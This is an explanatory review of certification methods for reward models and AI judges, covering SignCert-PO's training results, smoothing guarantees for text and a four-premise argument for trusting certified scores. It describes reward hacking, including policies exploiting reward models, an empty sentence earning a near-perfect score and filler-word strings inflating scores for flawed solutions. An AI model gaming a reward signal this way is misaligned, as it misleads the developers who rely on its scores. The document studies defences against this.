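Ono and colleagues prove that the last-layer radius is at least as large as the approximate radius for all parameters. A guarantee for the whole network would need the opposite inequality, because a sign that survives every small change to the last layer may still flip after an equally small change elsewhere. When they added random noise, responses with larger radii kept their signs more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for noise in the whole reward model and 0.67 for noise in the input embeddings.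 The radius is therefore useful for ranking responses by how fragile their signs are, but it certifies those signs only against changes to the last layer.

The SignCert-PO training method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where Δ_j is the response's radius. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but their features are 2 and 10 units from the group average, so their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training reinforces the first response less than usual and makes the second less likely, even though the reward model scored both above average.

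The method sets ε so that a fixed share of responses in each batch gets a negative multiplier. That share was 40% for the small Pythia model's result below. So ε is a tuning parameter, not an estimate of how far the reward model is from human preferences.

### What the training results show

Ono and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and to follow instructions. A larger gold model supplied the preferences for training the reward model and later judged the results. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a model's response to a reference response.

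| Task and model | Before RLHF | Standard RLHF | Best other method against reward hacking | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
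| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO has a clear lead in the first and fifth rows. In the other rows, its lead is small compared with the variation between runs, or it loses. It added almost no training time.

Much of the 39-point gain over standard RLHF in the first row comes from avoiding a late collapse. Standard training peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, but a developer without a gold model would not know when to stop. With a very weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the gold score collapsed under both standard RLHF and SignCert-PO.

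The certificate's geometry explains only part of the gain. When Ono and colleagues ignored the features and used only the size of the advantage, the win rate was still 54.3%. In their illustrative example with eight responses, the exploitative ones have small radii because their features are unusual, but in the real training runs, unusual features mattered much less than small advantages.

No people judged these responses. When other language models judged the same Pythia 1B summaries, SignCert-PO's win rate was 78.5% with one judge and 43.7% with another. SignCert-PO beat standard RLHF with every judge, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

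The reward model remained poor. During the Pythia 1B training, it agreed with the gold model on an average of 63% of comparisons under SignCert-PO and 53% under standard RLHF, compared with 50% for guessing. A large radius shows that only a large change to the last-layer weights would flip the sign, but the sign can still be wrong. The certificate would establish that the sign is correct only if some last-layer weights within the radius matched human preferences, which nobody has shown.

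### Guarantees for text and for AI judges

Certificates for text must cover a huge number of versions. If each of 20 words has four synonyms, the text has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), which develops fairness certificates for language models, says nobody can check every synonym substitution because there are too many combinations.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, adapt randomized smoothing to words. Their method hides randomly chosen words, fills the gaps with similar words, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. The certificate is supposed to cover every version of the text with up to d changed words. If s of the n original words stay visible, the chance that at least one changed word is among them is

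1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With 20 words, two of them visible, the chance is 10% for one changed word and 28% for three. In a task with two classes, certifying three changed words would then need a majority of more than 78%. A factor γ between 0 and 1, meant to reflect how well the replacements preserve meaning, can lower this requirement.

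The formula comes from work on images, where a deleted pixel can't affect the vote. But a synonym that replaces a hidden word still depends on that word. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad", every version might contain "bad" or one of its synonyms, and the vote could reverse completely. The factor γ can only make the bound smaller, so it does not appear to solve this problem.

Even if the proof were sound, the certificate would cover the wrong set of changes for many purposes. The method generates its noise from synonyms, but the certificate covers any d changed words, including ones that reverse the meaning. Wang and colleagues also apply it to mathematical word problems, where changing "more" to "fewer" can change the correct answer. A model certified against every one-word change would give the same answer to both versions of the problem.

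For models that take both images and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds an oracle that sorts the model's written answers into classes. The resulting guarantee covers only changes to the image and depends on the oracle sorting the answers correctly.

Other guarantees for reward models concern the training data. The number of near-copies of a response in a dataset can affect the scores a reward model learns. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a weighted training method for which adding a near-copy provably has little effect on the other scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives related proofs. The result assumes that people's preferences change only slightly between similar responses, which is doubtful when the responses differ by one crucial digit.

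*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) guarantees agreement with people instead of stability. A language model compares two responses and estimates how likely people are to agree with its choice. If the estimate is below a threshold, the model passes the case to a stronger model or gives no answer. The researchers set the threshold using about 500 human-labelled comparisons. For example, if the model disagrees with people on 12 of the 200 comparisons above a threshold, the true rate of disagreement is below about 9% with 90% confidence, so the threshold meets a 10% limit on disagreement.

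On Reddit summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the system judged 55.7% of the cases. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the chosen 90% confidence level. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) finds that such guarantees become unreliable when a judge picks from several responses, because higher confidence no longer reliably means less disagreement. The paper proposes a two-stage method to restore the guarantees.

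Unlike the others, this guarantee rests on human labels. However, it assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, and a language model trained to score well with the judge would soon produce cases that don't. None of these methods certifies a reward model's scores over a set of text edits that people have checked, and no published certificate appears to do so. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* bounds the total reward that an agent collects under attack, not a reward model's scores.

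### From a stable score to a trustworthy one

Let S be the set of all texts that the allowed edits can produce from responses with known scores. A developer who relies on a certificate to trust a reward model during training needs four premises:

1. The score stays stable over S.
2. Every edit in S is harmless.
3. The trained language model's responses stay within S.
4. The original scores were right.

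Together, these imply that the reward model scores the trained model's responses correctly, within the certified tolerance. A certificate proves only premise 1.

Establishing premise 1, stability, requires a valid proof, a correct program and the use of the exact model that the proof covers. A first-order approximation or a correlation is not enough. Randomized smoothing also allows a small chance of error for each certificate. If that chance is 0.1%, up to ten of 10,000 certificates would be wrong on average.

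People can check whether the edits a certificate covers are harmless by examining a random sample. If they find no harmful edits among 300, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. But a set of a million edits could still contain almost 10,000 harmful ones, and training a language model for higher scores is a way of searching for them. An audit should therefore also pay people to look for harmful edits within the rules, since a person with an image editor changed far more digit labels than an algorithm did at the same limit. A claim that every edit is harmless has full support only if the set is harmless by construction.

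Suppose a user asks which planet is closest to the Sun. A fluent answer that names Mercury scores 0.90, and a certificate proves that changing any one word moves the score by at most 0.05. Replacing "Mercury" with "Venus" makes the answer false, but its score must still be at least 0.85. If a clumsy correct answer scores 0.70, the certificate guarantees that the false answer scores higher. This is excessive invariance, and a tighter tolerance or a larger set of edits would make the invariance worse while making the certificate look stronger.

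Real reward models can be similarly insensitive. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered the inputs to a mathematics reward model in several ways and found that removing the question changed its ranking of solutions the least. A model that doesn't use the question can't detect a good solution to the wrong problem, though some of the stability of the ranking may be reasonable, because a solution often reveals the question.

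**Staying within the set.** RLHF produces new responses rather than editing a fixed collection of approved ones. One such response, a single empty sentence, earned a nearly perfect score from a mathematics reward model. To support premise 3, a developer could measure how many of the trained model's responses lie within S, and repeat this as training continues.

The developer could instead calculate a new certificate around each response as the model writes it. Every response would then be inside its own certified set, which satisfies premise 3. But nobody would have checked the response's original score, which makes premise 4 much harder to support.

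Cullen and colleagues warned that a certificate can apply to a wrong answer as well as a right one, so it does not establish that a reward model's original score is correct. At σ = 0.5, even a classifier that gave every input the same class with a probability of 0.75 would get a certified radius of 0.34 everywhere.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) makes the same point about models that score a recorded sequence of actions against a written instruction. Specialised reward models were more stable than general-purpose ones when the instruction was paraphrased, but a stable model can still score systematically too high or too low. Evidence for premise 4 has to come from comparing the model's scores with careful human judgments, or with a better standard where one exists.

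Weakness in any premise limits the conclusion. Suppose that, for a randomly chosen response, premise 1 has a 0.1% chance of failing, premise 2 has a 2% chance, premise 3 has a 10% chance and premise 4 has a 20% chance. Without knowing how the failures overlap, the developer can only conclude that there is at least a 67.9% chance that all four premises hold. Perfecting the proof would remove only the 0.1% chance of failure in premise 1, raising this minimum to 68%.

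### Exploits that a certificate can rule out

A conditional guarantee can still be useful if it covers an exploit that training would otherwise find. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that raise a reward model's score for flawed mathematical solutions. The smaller Skywork model's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same string raised its scores on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. These strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The larger Skywork model's score barely changed, and Qwen's fell.

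Adding "Therefore" to the end of a flawed solution doesn't repair it. A certificate that no string of such filler words can raise the reward model's score would prevent anyone from exploiting the model this way, and it would need little human checking. Testing could not replace the proof, because even 50 permitted words allow 50¹⁰⁰ different hundred-word strings. The certificate could rule out only score increases, since it doesn't matter if a hundred useless words lower a solution's score.

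Some guarantees need no noise or sampling. A program can convert lookalike Cyrillic letters to Latin ones before an English text reaches the reward model. All versions that differ only in these letters then become the same text and get the same score. The same approach works for extra spaces in ordinary prose. For a judge that compares two responses, a program can run the comparison in both orders and average the results, so that swapping the responses can't change the outcome.

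Such sets still need limits, because spaces can change what a Python program does, and lookalike letters matter if the user asks how to detect them. But people can check a few rules and their exceptions much more easily than millions of paraphrases.

For some tasks, a program can also replace human judgment of the result. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, however it is worded, and tests can show whether an edited program still works. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and that the tests cover what the user needs. Where these checks are good enough, a developer can reward correctness directly and use the reward model only for qualities such as clarity.

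### What to report with a certificate

A useful report would combine the certificate with tests on actual edits. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides a good statistical basis for these tests. It measures a reward model's confidence in the better response, using the Bradley–Terry probability, before and after each edit, which can reveal damage before any ranking reverses. If confidence falls by an average of 0.1 and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the effect size is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5.

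To test whether the fall could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual changes many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. They report a failure only if the fall is statistically significant and larger than a chosen tolerance. They also correct for testing ten kinds of edit, since ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

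However, these tests detect only lost confidence, so each harmless edit also needs a harmful edit of similar size for comparison. For example, changing "about 88 days" to "roughly 88 days" should leave the score almost unchanged, while changing it to "about 38 days" should lower the score.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) distinguishes rewording a policy from changing what it requires, in tests of models that judge whether an AI agent broke the policy. One judge changed its verdict from unsafe to safe when "is prohibited from" replaced "must not", which the paper counts as a failure. Another judge changed its verdict on a borderline marketing email when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. The paper does not count this as a failure, because the policy had changed in substance and human annotators also disagreed about the email.

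Reports should show how much the human auditors disagreed. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language models that grade answers, pairs of people had an average chance-corrected agreement (κ) of 0.80, which provides a baseline for the models' agreement. Reports should also include a control comparison of unedited responses.

The entries below are invented, but they show how a report could cover all four premises.

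| Item | Example entry | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Edit set | Up to three replacements per response from a published list of 400 synonym pairs | Defines S |
| Guarantee | The majority preference can't reverse for 71% of 2,000 pairs; 0.1% chance of error per pair | Premise 1 |
| Human audit | 600 random edits, five readers each; 6 judged harmful (1%, with a 95% interval up to about 2.2%) | Premise 2 |
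| Disagreement | κ = 0.72 between readers; 9% of preferences changed when nothing was edited | How far to trust the audit |
| Paired tests | Score fell for 83% of 600 matching factual errors | Checks for excessive invariance |
| Coverage | 12% of the trained model's responses lie within S | Premise 3 |
| Original rankings | 80% agreement with a majority of five readers; noise ceiling 88% | Premise 4 |

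The 12% coverage is the most important number in this table, and a developer who published only the 71% would leave it out. The certificate does not apply to the other 88% of what the trained model writes, so the developer would need new human judgments or an independent check, such as program tests, for those responses.
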